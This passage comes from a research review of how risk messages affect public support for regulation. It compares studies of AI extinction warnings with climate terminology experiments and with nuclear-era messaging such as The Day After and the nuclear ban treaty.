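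But the scores are purely relative. Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores must balance out around zero, and some message has to come last even if all 18 work. Suppose reading about jobs raises support for a licensing law by 8 percentage points, reading about children by 7 and reading about extinction by 5. Extinction would probably rank last, but a campaign that used it would still gain 5 points. The ranking could look the same if the three effects were 2, 1 and −1. Trippenbach and colleagues could not tell these cases apart because their study had no control group and no question about the law.

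Respondents also said which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, so the ranking reflects stated intentions, not actions. An average score can hide a committed minority. If a fifth of people find a message the most compelling and two-fifths find it the least compelling, it scores badly, but that fifth might supply most of a movement's volunteers.

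The paper's summary calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. A theme can also rank first without creating demand for a law. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, the top theme, but rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

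Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to general rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that such campaigns could produce only age limits for chatbots. Whether these campaigns would reduce catastrophic risks more than warning that AI could end humanity depends on which laws follow, and a ranking of messages doesn't measure that.

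They also argue that three years of prominent extinction warnings have failed to mobilise the public. They note that Google searches for "AI extinction" have stayed very low, though they acknowledge that search data are a crude measure. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. By this measure, 34% of people in the United States now count as aware of the risk from AI, up from 7% in the first survey. The warnings may have taught people about the danger without moving them to act.

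### Fear, remedies and personal distance

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction might be a weak message. They say they inferred these from research on other subjects rather than from direct experiments on AI.

People's reluctance to think about death is one possible explanation, but it fits the ranking poorly. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die defend themselves against the anxiety by dismissing the reminder or clinging harder to their existing beliefs. Yet weapons of mass destruction also kill people, and messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. The most powerful stories in the focus groups were about teenagers who killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots, and news of such deaths also produced far more Google searches than extinction did.

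Fear appeals are messages that try to persuade by frightening people. In an influential 1992 model of how they work, the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed that a frightened person judges how serious the threat is and whether anything can be done about it. According to the model, people who see a serious threat and a workable remedy tend to act on the danger, while those who see no remedy tend to manage their fear by denying the danger or avoiding the subject. Most research on fear appeals is about health, where the remedy is usually something an individual can do, such as giving up smoking. An individual can't regulate AI companies alone, so a warning about AI has to persuade people that a law would work and that their support for it would count.

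Roniger's results fit this model fairly well. Readers who felt more fear were more supportive of regulation, but believing that regulation would be effective seemed to matter even more, which may be why the hopeful article did at least as well as the frightening one. Support for a pause, by contrast, was higher among readers who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more hope. These links are only correlations, though, and someone who already favoured regulation might have been readier to think it effective. Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which hints at the resistance that Trippenbach and colleagues expect.

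Trippenbach and colleagues also blame exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly repeated doubling adds up. Something that doubles every year is 1,024 times as large after ten years, but someone who expects it to grow by its original size each year would predict only 11 times. A person who thinks this way will find a story about AI rapidly improving itself unrealistic. If this bias were the main obstacle, telling people outright that powerful AI is close should make them more concerned. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and Zhang told different groups that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those given the early date were not significantly more alarmed. This is some evidence against the explanation, but the experiment was about jobs, and participants may not have believed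 the date.

The remaining explanation, that an AI takeover resembles nothing in people's own lives, has the best support. Ward and colleagues, in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a risk from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about one identifiable victim raised it more than those that gave statistics. The most compelling was an invented story about a future victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. A danger can therefore be vivid before it has happened. Real events may also make the danger vivid, and Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends placing an actual break-in by an OpenAI model between present problems and future catastrophes.

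Ward and colleagues measured concern, not support for policy, and one can change without the other even when a risk feels personal. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories about their own lives with an AI system that knew their circumstances. The story in one experiment (1,007 people) was about a long wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding, and in the other (894 people) it was about a cyberattack on satellites. For comparison, other participants read an expert's text on the same topic or wrote about something unrelated.

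The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. Compared with the expert's text, the personal story made the risk feel closer by about the same amount for both topics, 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Policy attitudes moved by 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. Compared with unrelated writing, the effect on attitudes was not statistically significant for science funding and was 0.67 for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected satellites to be the less polarising topic. They also used more sensitive attitude questions in the satellite experiment, so the two topics are not perfectly comparable.

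A risk can be communicated even if few people have experienced it, as with cyberattacks on satellites. Extinction is harder to convey through a personal story because it leaves no survivors, but a writer can describe the days before it or a smaller disaster of the same kind. None of these experiments tested a personal story about human extinction, so the effect of such a story on support for AI regulation is unknown.

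Some people understand a warning about extinction but still think other problems matter more. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines reactions to the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In its survey, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason, given by 36%, was that other priorities were more important. A more frightening or more personal message would not answer that objection. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war may even have prompted it, though Rethink Priorities could not tell from its data.

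## Does stronger language about climate change raise support for climate policy?

Researchers have tested alarming language about climate change on much larger samples than alarming language about AI, and have more often measured support for policy as well as concern. Calling the problem a "crisis" or an "emergency" makes almost no difference to support for climate policy. Longer messages sometimes raise support, but only by a few points. In the largest experiment, a frightening message seemed to lower support among people who already doubted climate change.

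### Changing only the name

In 2019 the *Guardian* announced that it would replace "climate change" with "climate emergency, crisis or breakdown". Its editor-in-chief, Katharine Viner, thought the old phrase was "rather passive and gentle", according to USC Price School's *Just say “climate change”*. The effect of stronger wording is easier to test than that of most frames, because researchers can change one phrase and leave the rest of the text alone.

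In *Upping the ante?* (Feldman and Hart, 2021), more than 2,300 people saw fictitious Twitter posts that looked like news from the Associated Press. The posts used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency", and they covered the effects of climate change, responses to it, or both. Participants then answered questions about their fear and hope, whether people could solve the problem together, which policies they supported and what political action they intended to take. The choice of term affected none of these. If the groups were equal in size, about 770 people saw each term, enough to detect all but a small effect.

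Readers found the news less credible and less newsworthy when it used "climate emergency" than when it used "climate change", though Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021) describes the loss of credibility as small. Readers may expect a news agency to sound neutral, so the term might not have the same effect when a campaign group uses it. The subject of the posts mattered more than the term. According to Grist, stories about action tended to make people hopeful, and readers found stories about solutions more credible.

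Some earlier studies reported that the word "crisis" backfired. In a 2013 experiment that Grist describes, students who read about a "climate crisis" were the least concerned, and those who read about "climate disruption" were the most. *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling* found a backfire in Taiwan among people with a conservative outlook. Feldman and Hart also looked for differences by ideology, and found neither pattern.

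Bruine de Bruin, Kruke and Sinatra (2024), in *Should We Change the Term We Use for “Climate Change”?*, randomly gave 5,137 Americans questions containing one of five terms. Grist reported that about 70% were concerned about "climate change" and "global warming", 65% about "climate crisis" and "climate emergency", and 48% about "climate justice". With roughly 1,000 people per term, the 95% confidence interval around a 5-point gap between two terms runs from about 1 to 9 points. So "climate crisis" may raise only slightly less concern than "climate change", but these results don't suggest that it raises more.

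Willingness to support climate-friendly policies varied less, though it was lowest for "climate justice". USC Price School concludes that the gentler approach "is more effective", which fits the results for concern but overstates those for policy support. Party made a much bigger difference than wording. When the question used "global warming", 96% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans were willing to support such policies. Democratic support was close to its maximum whatever the term, so a change in wording could have raised support much more among Republicans.

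Activists use "climate justice" to draw attention to the harm that climate change does to poor people, who have done least to cause it, so respondents may have been answering a different question, not just a more strongly worded one. Blyler, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Do low-income groups respond more positively to “climate justice”*, repeated the comparison with 1,048 residents of Los Angeles County. Even low-income residents, who would benefit most from climate justice, were least concerned and least supportive of climate policy when the question used that term.

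Goldwert, Van Bavel and Vlasceanu (2024), in *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action*, tested ten terms, from "carbon emissions" to "global boiling", on 6,132 people in two experiments. In the first, which covered 63 countries, 74% of people were willing to act. In the second, which covered only the United States, 57% were. The term used made no difference to either figure. Ordinary significance tests can't show that there is no effect, so the researchers also used a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit "no difference" and "some difference", and found that it strongly favoured no difference.

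In the American experiment, the term also had no effect on concern or on support for policies such as carbon taxes (Young, 2025, *Calling it the 'climate crisis' doesn't spur more action*). But only 1,601 people took part. If they were split evenly among ten terms, each group had about 160 people, and chance alone could have produced a difference of up to about 11 percentage points between two terms in the share willing to act. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect of any one term, but the evidence against a small effect comes mainly from the larger studies.

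Telling people that scientists consider climate change a crisis doesn't seem to raise support for public action. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports an experiment on 10,527 people. Some read that scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and others also read that scientists agree that this is a crisis. The basic message corrected many people's underestimates of the scientific agreement (by 0.47 standard deviations) and slightly strengthened their beliefs about climate change, but did not directly raise support for public action. Adding the statement about a crisis had no further effect.

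### A message of doom in 63 countries

A single word gives readers no new facts or arguments. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) compared much fuller messages. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*. Some of the messages were exercises, such as writing a letter to a child who would read it in about 2055. Two others appealed to patriotism, which belongs with moral frames.

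The message of doom said that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought. It said that anyone worried mainly about polar bears, glaciers and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The text included pictures, and participants rated their emotions before and after reading it.

| Outcome | Measure | Largest gain from any message | Effect of the doom message |
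|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Rated accuracy of four statements, such as "Climate change is a global emergency" (0 to 100) | 2.3 points, from making climate change feel closer | Somewhere between about zero and 2.3 points |
| Policy support | Agreement with nine policies, including carbon taxes and protected forests (0 to 100) | 2.6 points, from the letter to a child | No loss on average, but lower support among people with low to moderate belief |
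| Sharing | Willingness to post a tip about eating less meat and dairy | 12.1%, from the doom message | 12.1% more sharing |
| Effort | Pages of a dull number-search task, each paying for one tree (0 to 8) | None | Fewer trees |

The doom message did best when judged only by sharing, which Vlasceanu and colleagues measured as willingness to post a tip on social media. Posting takes a few seconds, and the measure excluded the third of participants who did not use social media. The result may help explain why alarming messages look successful online, where sharing is what people can see.

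Support for climate policy fell among readers whose initial belief in climate change was below about 65 on the 100-point scale. Average belief was 85.7, so these readers were a minority, but a campaign would most need to persuade them. This finding is less certain than the averages because the researchers did not measure belief before people read the messages and had to estimate it from their later answers. The letter to a child, by contrast, raised policy support at almost every level of belief.

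The fall in tree planting has at least two plausible explanations. Frightened readers may have felt that planting a few trees was useless against such a large threat. The messages that reduced planting also took the longest to complete, and the tree task always came last, so participants may instead have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five messages appeared to increase planting, but the doom message was not among them. About half of all participants completed all eight pages, so there was limited room for any message to increase effort.

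People's attitudes also did not reliably predict their effort. Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, used data from 60 countries and found that liberals believed in climate change and supported climate policy more than conservatives did, but found no significant difference between the two groups in tree planting.

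Vlasceanu and colleagues offer an online tool for finding the best message for a particular audience. In one of their examples, the message about scientific agreement raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. But the Romanian sample had only 411 people divided among 12 groups, about 34 in each. Differences of that size between countries could easily be due to chance, and the researchers advise testing such results before relying on them.

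Later American experiments also produced modest effects. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known messages on 13,544 people. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 approaches to encouraging public, political and financial advocacy among 31,324 people in the United States. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) attributes the success to positive messages.

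### Giving a different reason for the same policy

If fear doesn't persuade doubters, a campaigner might stop talking about climate risk and argue that the same policies would create jobs or clean the air. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, tested this idea in two experiments on a total of 1,675 Americans. Some participants read the usual argument, that cutting emissions would reduce the risks of climate change. Others read that it would bring economic benefits such as innovation and green jobs, build stronger communities or improve public health. (National security is another possible reason, which other researchers have tested separately.)

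Bernauer and McGrath combined the answers into measures of support for government policy, intentions to change one's own behaviour, and "environmental citizenship", meaning readiness to become active on the issue. None of the alternative reasons reliably raised any of these measures more than climate risk did. Among people who did not consider climate change a serious problem, some of the alternative reasons had estimated effects on policy support that were fairly large but negative relative to climate risk, and none was statistically significant. These results do not support an earlier study's suggestion that doubters would respond best to other reasons, even though Bernauer and McGrath deliberately reused much of that study's wording.

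The researchers concluded that governments should keep climate risk as their main argument, since changing it would take time, money and attention for an uncertain gain. This advice is sensible if the choice is between one argument and another. But probably only two or three hundred people read each text in each experiment, and far fewer of them were doubters, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit.

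The evidence on health messages is more favourable than Bernauer and McGrath's result suggests. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a systematic review, includes five studies that compared people who read about the health effects of climate change with people who read nothing or something unrelated. In four of the five, the health message raised support for government action or climate policy. This doesn't contradict Bernauer and McGrath, who compared health messages with messages about climate risk. The review also describes a study of 7,500 adults in which health messages raised support more than environmental, economic and migration messages. However, participants chose which of two messages made them more supportive, so the study has much the same weakness as the ranking of AI messages by Trippenbach and colleagues.

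### Why the effects are so small

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues favour familiarity as an explanation. In their survey, 88% of people recognised "climate change" and only 33% "climate justice", and people who did not know a term were less likely to express concern or support policy. This is a correlation, and people who follow the news might both know more terms and care more about the climate. Familiarity also explains concern better than it explains action. In the New York University experiments, "global boiling" made no detectable difference, although it should have done badly if unfamiliar words put people off.

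Feldman suggests almost the opposite, that people have heard the strong terms so often that they no longer notice them. She told Grist that readers may be "lumping these different terms all together". In one count, "climate crisis" was 20 times as common in 2021 as in 2018, and "climate emergency" 76 times. Both explanations could be right if "crisis" is too new for some readers and overused for others. A researcher could separate them by testing the terms on people who have seldom heard them. The strong terms should do worst with these people if unfamiliarity weakens them, and best if overuse does.

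Saturation can affect whole arguments as well as words. Nearly everyone in a climate experiment, including the control group, has already heard that climate change is dangerous, which political scientists call pre-treatment. Suppose years of warnings have raised support for a carbon tax from 40% to 60%, and one more warning raises it to 60.5%. An experiment testing that last warning would measure an effect of half a point, although the earlier warnings had added 20 points. The 27-country experiment fits this account, because its messages worked better on people who were less familiar with them.

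Bernauer and McGrath add that many people's attitudes to climate policy rest on things a short text can't change, such as ideology, income and the norms of their social circle. The 35-point gap between Democrats and Republicans, compared with the tiny differences between terms, supports this. But even sceptics can become more worried about climate change, though not much more willing to accept a policy. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, 935 climate sceptics each read one newspaper article. Those who read about climate change came to see it as more urgent, by 0.23 standard deviations. On an index that also covered policy support, actions and donations, their scores rose by only 0.07, mostly because of the change in beliefs about urgency.

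The texts may also be too weak. A few posts are a poor approximation of years of news coverage, and Feldman thinks longer exposure might make more difference. This explanation is convincing for the experiments on single terms but less so for the tournament, where some participants spent several minutes writing about the future and the best message still added only 2.6 points to policy support. A ceiling effect cannot fully explain the tournament result either, since average policy support was 72.2 out of 100.

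### Differences between climate change and newer risks

Climate change has been in the news for decades, so most people in climate experiments had already heard the warnings. Warnings about AI are more recent, and the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys suggest that most Americans have yet to absorb them. People may well respond more to a warning that is new to them. Null results from climate experiments are therefore weak evidence that warnings about AI won't work, but better evidence of what to expect once those warnings have become routine.

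Party positions on climate are also unusually entrenched. Kotz, Giese and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, found that politicians in eight countries were even more divided than citizens. In such a setting, an American who hears "climate crisis" may learn more about the speaker's party than about the climate. AI has not yet divided voters in this way. Most Republicans and most Democrats in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted stricter regulation, so a strong phrase about AI probably reveals less about who is using it. (How climate became a party issue in the first place is a separate question.)

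About half of Americans say they have personally felt the effects of global warming, according to Grist. Hardly anyone has experienced a catastrophe caused by AI, so people may rely more on how others describe that risk.

These differences suggest that language could matter more for newer risks, but the larger effect could be to reduce support for regulation. The doom message lowered policy support among people who were unconvinced about climate change, a small part of the sample. In the poll that Jain describes, a large majority did not think extinction from AI was likely. If doubters react to AI warnings as they did to the climate message, the loss of support among them could outweigh the gain among believers. To test this, researchers would need to measure people's beliefs about AI before showing them a warning, and then ask about a specific law.

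## What has moved public opinion on nuclear weapons and nuclear power?

Most experiments on warnings about AI and climate change use a few paragraphs of text. Americans received a much stronger warning about nuclear war in November 1983, when about 100 million of them watched a two-hour film about it on the same evening. The film made people care more about nuclear war and become more willing to do something about it, but it barely changed their opinions on nuclear policy. Decades later, short official criticisms of a nuclear treaty changed opinions about policy more than the film had.

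### A nuclear war on prime-time television

*The Day After*, a film made by the ABC television network, follows doctors, farmers, students and airmen around Lawrence, Kansas, and Kansas City before and after a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. By the end, many of those who survived the explosions are dying of radiation sickness.

*‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) describes the campaigns surrounding the broadcast. The nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, used the film to recruit. Its groups organised viewing parties and wrote discussion guides, and members of Physicians for Social Responsibility alone appeared on more than 150 television and 100 radio programmes. One activist boasted that ABC was doing a $7 million advertising job for the cause. Conservatives also expected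 the film to sway the public. William Rusher, publisher of *National Review*, predicted "an ignorant public hysteria".

*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports telephone surveys of random samples of Americans, conducted before and after the film *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast. It also examines how people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform opinions about armaments or nuclear war, and no new antinuclear crusade followed. The one surprise was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped President Ronald Reagan, whose policies the nuclear freeze movement opposed.

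For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed the same people two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. They found substantial changes, but mostly on questions that the well-publicised opinion polls had not included.

| Outcome | After the broadcast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Salience of nuclear war | Higher | Schofield and Pavelchak |
| Intention to take part in antinuclear activity | Higher, especially among viewers | Schofield and Pavelchak |
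| Belief that one's own political action could help prevent war | Lower | Schofield and Pavelchak |
| Expected chance of surviving a nuclear war, and wish to survive it | Lower | Schofield and Pavelchak |
| Support for the nuclear freeze | Unchanged | A George Washington University poll cited by Overpeck |
| Views on defence armaments | Not transformed | Crossen and colleagues |
| Support for President Reagan | Higher | Crossen and colleagues |

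These results are compatible, because they concern different outcomes. (The two findings of no change may not be independent, since one of Crossen's co-authors, William Adams, taught at George Washington University.)

Many of the changes Schofield and Pavelchak found occurred in the whole sample, not just among people who had watched the film. They concluded that the publicity and controversy had contributed to its impact. Suppose the share of people who call nuclear war a top concern rises from 40% to 52% among viewers and from 40% to 50% among everyone else. Watching the film could then account for only about 2 points of the viewers' 12-point increase. The other 10 points must come from something that reached both groups, such as news coverage or conversations at work.

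Schofield and Pavelchak's results could have causes other than news coverage of *The Day After*. Three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe, which could have worried even people who had not heard of the film. Answering a long survey about nuclear war might also have made people think more about it. The researchers had no similar public to compare their respondents with, because none had missed the film and the events around it.

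The first survey may also have come too late to capture opinion before the warnings began. On 30 October, three weeks before the broadcast, the astronomer Carl Sagan introduced the theory of "nuclear winter" in *Parade*, a magazine with about 80 million readers. He warned that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken the sky, freeze crops and threaten the human species (Powell, 2023, *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*). Some of the people Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed in early November had probably already read the article.

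Crossen and colleagues avoided most of these problems by measuring opinion within a single evening, when little else could have influenced it. But this meant they could not detect changes that took days of discussion to develop. The George Washington University poll and the later survey by Schofield and Pavelchak therefore complement each other, but neither can show how the film affected opinion over several years.

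### Why fear did not become support for the freeze

New information usually changes someone's opinion on a policy only if the person receives it, understands it, finds it credible, did not already believe it, and sees how it bears on the choice between policies. *The Day After* reached an enormous audience and was easy to understand, but it gave viewers little information they did not already believe and little sense of which policies it favored.

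In a late 1981 poll that Overpeck cites, three-quarters of Americans thought nuclear war would come within a few years. Powell finds that such expectations peaked in 1982 and were already falling when *The Day After* was broadcast in 1983. Reagan could plausibly claim that the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know".

The film also gave viewers no reason to prefer a freeze to the existing policy of deterrence, under which each side kept enough weapons to retaliate against an attack. In Entman's terms, the film-makers defined a problem without identifying a cause or recommending a remedy. They turned down help from the Department of Defense, which wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union. A viewer convinced by the film that nuclear war would be horrible could conclude either that the superpowers should stop building weapons or that America needed enough of them to deter an attack.

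A television news programme followed two politically active families who did this. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, expected the film to spur people into action. Gene Levy, who supported deterrence, called it propaganda meant to stop Americans from defending themselves. Neither family could name a specific part of the film it agreed or disagreed with.

By 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans also already supported the freeze, so even a persuasive film could have won over only the remaining two in ten. About as many Americans suspected that the Soviet Union would not honour an agreement. If 80% of the public held each view, at least 60% held both. The film could not reassure them because it did not address inspections or Soviet compliance.

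The freeze had broad support but did not become American policy, and Reagan won 49 of the 50 states in 1984. Fear of atomic weapons had not been enough to secure international control of them in 1946 either. But polls do not measure all of a movement's influence. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024), in *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China*, credit the mass demonstrations of the early 1980s with giving new impetus to arms talks, and public pressure with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Both claims are about people who organised and marched, and the level of support in a poll is a poor guide to how many people will do that.

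Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, predicted that the film *The Day After* would make people less likely to act, because it created fear without showing viewers a clear way to remove the threat. Schofield and Pavelchak's results support part of this argument. Viewers came away less confident that their own actions could prevent a war, and their emotional reactions became more passive, yet they were more likely to intend to act. These intentions do not show whether viewers followed through. Overpeck notes many rallies and discussions around the broadcast, but the freeze movement had planned much of this activity in advance.

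Research on American high-school students suggests why the same warning might have opposite effects. Powell describes a 1986 analysis of surveys from 1975 to 1984 in which Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman separated nuclear concern (frequent worry about nuclear war) from nuclear despair (a belief that annihilation is likely and humanity will probably not survive). The two were uncorrelated. Concerned students tended to be more interested in government and more inclined to take part in politics, while despairing students tended to be less so. These are correlations, so general alienation might have caused both the despair and the lack of interest in politics. Still, a survey that asks only whether people are "worried" would not separate concern from despair.

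Sagan tried to prevent despair by adding a box headed "Something you can do" to his *Parade* article. It suggested writing to Reagan and to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Powell points out how small this remedy was compared with the end of civilisation, and a reader could reasonably doubt that a letter would make any difference.

Polls about another television drama produced similar results. In 1987 ABC broadcast *Amerika*, a series about life in the United States under Soviet domination. According to a column from the Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987), Adams asked people before and after the series whether the country spent too much, too little or about the right amount on its military. Beforehand, 45% said too much, 15% too little and 39% about right. Among viewers afterwards, the figures were 42%, 15% and 42%. The series did not increase the share who wanted more military spending,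 so the lack of effect in 1983 was not limited to films with an antinuclear message.

### Did the film change Reagan's mind?

Admirers of *The Day After* sometimes credit it with turning Reagan towards arms control, and eventually towards the 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. If that were true, the film's effect on Reagan would matter more than its effect on the 100 million other people who watched it.

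After watching an advance tape of the film, Reagan wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October that it "left me greatly depressed", but he concluded that America had to do all it could "to have a deterrent" and prevent a nuclear war. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 18 November, two days before the broadcast, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to "take it over" by presenting it as a reason to continue existing policy.

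The administration carried out the plan by having Secretary of State George Shultz appear on ABC straight after the film. He told viewers that American policy had for decades been based on the view that nuclear war was unacceptable. This may help explain why the broadcast benefited Reagan. The freeze movement had spent months preparing to use the film, but the White House was able to use a single interview to present its own policy as the way to prevent the war viewers had just watched.

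Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan still insisted on deploying new missiles in Europe, and he wanted faster research on missile defence, a programme he had announced eight months before the broadcast. The broadcast may have influenced him more slowly, but that influence would be very hard to separate from everything else that worried him that autumn. His diary entry for 18 November, for example, describes a "most sobering" briefing on the plan for responding to a nuclear attack. He also wrote in that entry that the Soviets were so afraid of being attacked that the United States should assure them it had no such intention.

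### Turning people against the nuclear ban treaty

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons commits its members not to possess nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons produced it without the involvement of the nuclear powers or their allies (Müller and Wunderlich, *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*, 2020). The American government has tried to discredit the treaty ever since.

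Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, tested whether official criticism of the treaty sways the public. They ran a survey experiment with 1,219 Americans, a population that mostly favours disarmament in principle. Some participants saw official arguments against the treaty, and others saw group cues, which describe what social groups think of it.

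Both kinds of message could turn people against the treaty to ban nuclear weapons, but official arguments were more effective, especially those about security and institutions. A security argument might be that the treaty would weaken deterrence, and an institutional one that it would undermine older agreements on nuclear weapons. None of the messages had much effect on people's opposition to the weapons themselves.

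The effects of the official arguments were probably large, because the experiment could not easily have detected small ones. If each version of the survey went to between 200 and 250 people, the margin of error on a difference between two versions would be 9 or 10 percentage points. But the measured effects may be exaggerated, as statistically significant results from small groups often are. Participants also answered soon after reading messages that all opposed the treaty, whereas in a real debate its supporters would reply.

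Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, checked the analysis for the Institute for Replication. They reproduced the main finding from the original data, found no coding errors that undermined it, and got similar results with a different measure of party identity. This makes a mistake in the analysis unlikely. They did not recruit a new sample of Americans, so their check does not show that one would respond in the same way.

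They also found that security arguments affected women's support for the treaty more than men's, while institutional arguments affected men's more. Only about 600 people of each sex were divided among several messages, so this difference should be tested in a larger experiment before campaigners rely on it. In their reply, *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2023), Herzog and colleagues maintained that messages against the treaty can significantly weaken support for it, even though most Americans want to eliminate nuclear weapons.

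### Strong support for treaties that few people know

A few sentences changed opinions about a treaty when a two-hour film did not change opinions about the freeze, probably in part because most people know very little about nuclear treaties. In autumn 2023 Smetana and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans about New START, then the last agreement limiting the American and Russian arsenals. Only 15% knew what it covered, and about half had never heard of it. After the researchers explained the treaty, 94% called it important for American security.

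Only 14% opposed negotiating a replacement with Russia, and 88% favoured talks with China. Support for talks with Russia ranged from 84% to 88% among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Respondents were asked whether they agreed or disagreed that the United States should negotiate, a format that tends to inflate support, and negotiating is a milder commitment than accepting a particular deal. But the result is not limited to Americans. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024) found almost 90% approval for an arms control deal with China across five countries.

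The most common objection was that the other side would cheat. In the American survey, 39% chose this as the most compelling reason against talks with China and 29% against talks with Russia. Americans had the same worry about the freeze in 1982. Smetana and colleagues warn that politicians could easily exploit this worry, and they cite the Iran nuclear deal, which became a partisan issue in the United States. They advise supporters to explain how inspectors would detect cheating, since the case for arms control does not depend on the two sides trusting each other.

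The same three researchers developed the argument in *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025). They argue that because arms control is technical, people judge treaties by simple frames, and experts and politicians can change opinions by appealing to those frames. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control*, they tested this theory with a survey in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, followed by an experiment on messages from experts and politicians. They ran the experiment only in the United States and Britain, which both have nuclear weapons, so it is a weak guide to how Germans or Poles, who depend on allies' weapons, would respond to such messages.

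Logan (2025) notes in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* that public support for using nuclear weapons is easy to change. Logan argues that the public and national security elites think differently about these weapons partly because the public knows little about them and pays them little attention. Changes in public opinion could matter because Smetana, Sukin and colleagues found in *Atomic Responsiveness* that public support can make elites more willing to endorse nuclear first use.

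Supporters of arms control can use elite cues too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, built a campaign around President Trump's statements in favour of nuclear restraint, with posters and advertisements in Washington. The group's *Risky Business* reports millions of impressions, which measure how often the material appeared, not how many people changed their minds. Quoting Trump still makes sense, because Republicans who would ignore an antinuclear group might listen to him.

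### Nuclear power and the choice between risks

*The China Syndrome*, the film that gave an ABC executive the idea for *The Day After*, was a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. It opened in March 1979, about two weeks before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Protests against nuclear power followed, and the film became associated with them. Nobody can say how much of the reaction was due to the film rather than the accident.

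In a 1989 article, the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani described how American media had interpreted nuclear power since 1945 through competing "packages", each a set of arguments and images organised around a central frame. The "progress" package presents nuclear power as a path to economic growth. "Runaway" presents it as a technology that people can no longer control, and "public accountability" presents it as a product of companies that put profit before safety. In "devil's bargain", society has accepted cheap energy in exchange for harm later.

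A reactor near Detroit partly melted down in 1966 without becoming a major national story. Gamson and Modigliani thought this was because the progress package still had no serious rival. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, journalists could draw on several other packages. The two accidents differed in many ways besides framing, so the comparison does not prove that framing caused the difference in attention. In Gamson and Modigliani's account, people combine what they see in the media with their own experience and conversations, so media frames alone do not determine opinion.

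*From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island* examines 34 years of American antinuclear rhetoric and finds that opponents' arguments changed after important events. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* argues that the 1986 Chernobyl accident strengthened the runaway and public accountability frames, partly because few news reports compared the accident with the safety record of American plants. In 2001, rising energy costs and blackouts in California helped supporters of nuclear power change the subject from accidents to energy supply.

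People interpreted the Chernobyl accident differently. Poortinga (2014) describes research in which people who already opposed nuclear power became more negative after the accident because they took it as evidence that the technology is inherently unsafe. People who lived farther away could more easily attribute it to local conditions that did not apply to their own country.

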